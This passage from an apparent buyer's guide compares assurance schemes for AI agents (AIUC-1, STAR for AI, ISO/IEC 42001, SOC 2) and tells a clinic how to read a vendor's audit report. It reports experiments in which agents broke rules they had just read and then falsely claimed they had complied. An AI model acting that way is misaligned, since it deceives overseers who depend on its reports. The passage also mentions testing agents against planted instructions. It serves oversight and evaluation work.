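The two agent overlays could become the most detailed free guidance on these problems, because the catalogue already covers least privilege, separation of duties and software authentication. NIST is developing them in stages and taking public comment on drafts. The overlays don't come with a certificate, and neither SOC 2 nor HIPAA requires a company to use them. If a vendor says it "aligns with" an agent overlay, the clinic should ask which draft or version it means and who checked the claim.

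### How the schemes compare

The table covers the three schemes through which a company can show outsiders some result.

| Assumption that fails | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI and its matrix | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Activity logs; a unique agent identity is optional | Controls on identity and access | Event logs, without a duty to record who asked |
| Stable access | Limits on data and tools; quarterly reviews of people's access | Controls on access, which the company adapts to its agents | Whatever the company decides its risks require |
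| Independent checking | An outside test of the agent; separation of duties is optional | Assessors independent of the developers | Internal and external audits of the management system |
| Conduct under rules | Tests of tool calls and out-of-scope outputs | Adversarial testing where applicable | The company monitors the agent itself |
| Repeatable behaviour | Tests at least every three months | Frequency depends on risk | Yearly audits of the system, not the agent |

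AIUC-1 does best on the last two rows, where SOC 2 is weakest. None of the schemes solves the problem of one agent approving another's code. An outside tester can check whether the billing agent obeys a planted instruction, but that test doesn't show whether the reviewing agent misses the same faults in a code change as the agent that wrote it.

For identity and access, the table of SOC 2 requests may help the company more than any certificate would. The company can give the billing agent its own account and limit it to one patient at a time without a new standard.

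### Are certified agents safer?

The best argument for AIUC-1 is that someone tests the agent. In the experiments on instructions and handbooks, agents broke rules they had just read, then reported that they had complied. An auditor who reads policies and asks questions would miss this, but a tester who gives the agent a forbidden task and checks what it did has a fair chance of catching it.

Sources disagree on how much of the standard requires such testing. Mindgard, which sells agent testing, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that documents alone can't satisfy the security, safety and reliability areas. Zeltser advises buyers to check the testing in the safety and society areas, because documents can be enough for some controls there. The July text partly supports both. It requires outside tests every three months for harmful outputs, which fall under safety, but in the society area a company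 mainly supplies the AI developer's own test results on cyber and weapons misuse.

Critics also object to AIUC's several roles. It writes the standard, helps companies prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor chooses the auditor, who may want the vendor's business again next year. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

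AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* lends this some support. It argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest, and that compulsory liability insurance for AI developers would be better because insurers would risk their own capital. But AIUC-1 is voluntary and lets the vendor pick its auditor, which is the practice LawAI criticises.

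If another insurer bears most of the losses, AIUC has less reason to refuse a certificate than its founders suggest. A clinic could ask who underwrites the policy and whether AIUC shares the losses.

Audit firms have a stake in AIUC-1 too. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, not as a consultant, which limits the conflict of interest, but it earns fees from the assessments. KPMG has a certified agent and is joining the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of security leaders who help shape the standard. Much of the published praise for AIUC-1 therefore comes from firms that sell it, are certified under it or help write it, though this doesn't make anyone's test results wrong.

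AIUC has acknowledged some of these limits to the Financial Stability Board. It said that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". If one company designs the tests for hundreds of agents, an attack it hasn't thought of could work on many of them.

Because certification is voluntary, a vendor can also choose to submit its easiest agent. Schellman says that companies usually start with the riskiest one, but Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define an agent. A vendor can therefore decide for itself what counts as part of the agent it submits. The billing company could certify the agent that fetches documents and put the badge on its website, even though nobody outside the company had tested the agent that edits claims.

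There is little public evidence that certified agents fail less often than others. A fair comparison would need incident rates for similar agents doing similar work, and even then, careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which could skew the results. Insurers' claims records could eventually provide better evidence. In the scheme's defense, it is new, and SOC 2 has operated for much longer without good evidence of this kind either. For now, a certificate suggests that somebody tested the agent, but it is only weak evidence that the agent will behave well later.

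### What a clinic should read

A clinic considering the billing company's service should ask for the full SOC 2 report, not just the opinion or a badge. It can find most of what matters about the agent in six places.

1. The opinion. Check that it is a Type 2 report, which months it covers and whether it includes processing integrity and privacy as well as security. A qualified opinion needs an explanation.
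2. The system description. Look for the agent by name or function. It should be clear which records the agent can open, what it does without approval and whose model it runs on.
3. The AI developer. Companies often leave a supplier's controls out of the report, which auditors call the carve-out method. If the billing company has done this, the clinic needs to know how it checks the developer, and whether the two have the business associate contract that HIPAA requires.
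4. The tests. Find the tests of access and change management, and see what the auditor sampled from. "Application code" or "new employees" suggests that the auditor missed the agent. The clinic can ask whether the sample included changes to the agent's instructions and model.
5. The exceptions. An exception for a service account that nobody owned may matter more to the clinic than five late training certificates.
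6. The clinic's own duties. Most reports list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as telling the company when a member of the clinic's staff leaves. A clinic that ignores this list can't rely fully on the auditor's conclusions.

If the company also has an AIUC-1 certificate, the clinic should check that it covers the billing agent, with the tools, model version and patient data used in the live service. Zeltser recommends asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The clinic should also ask what failed during testing and how the company fixed it. A list of faults with dates for the repairs and retests is more convincing than a statement that testing found no faults.

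Zeltser also recommends that buyers check for ISO/IEC 42001, since AIUC-1 doesn't cover the management system around the agent. This is reasonable for a hospital group with a procurement team. A small clinic would probably learn more by asking the billing company for the log of one corrected claim. The log should identify the agent, the model version, the person or notice that started the task, and every record the agent opened. If the company can't produce this log, it probably couldn't reconstruct a breach.
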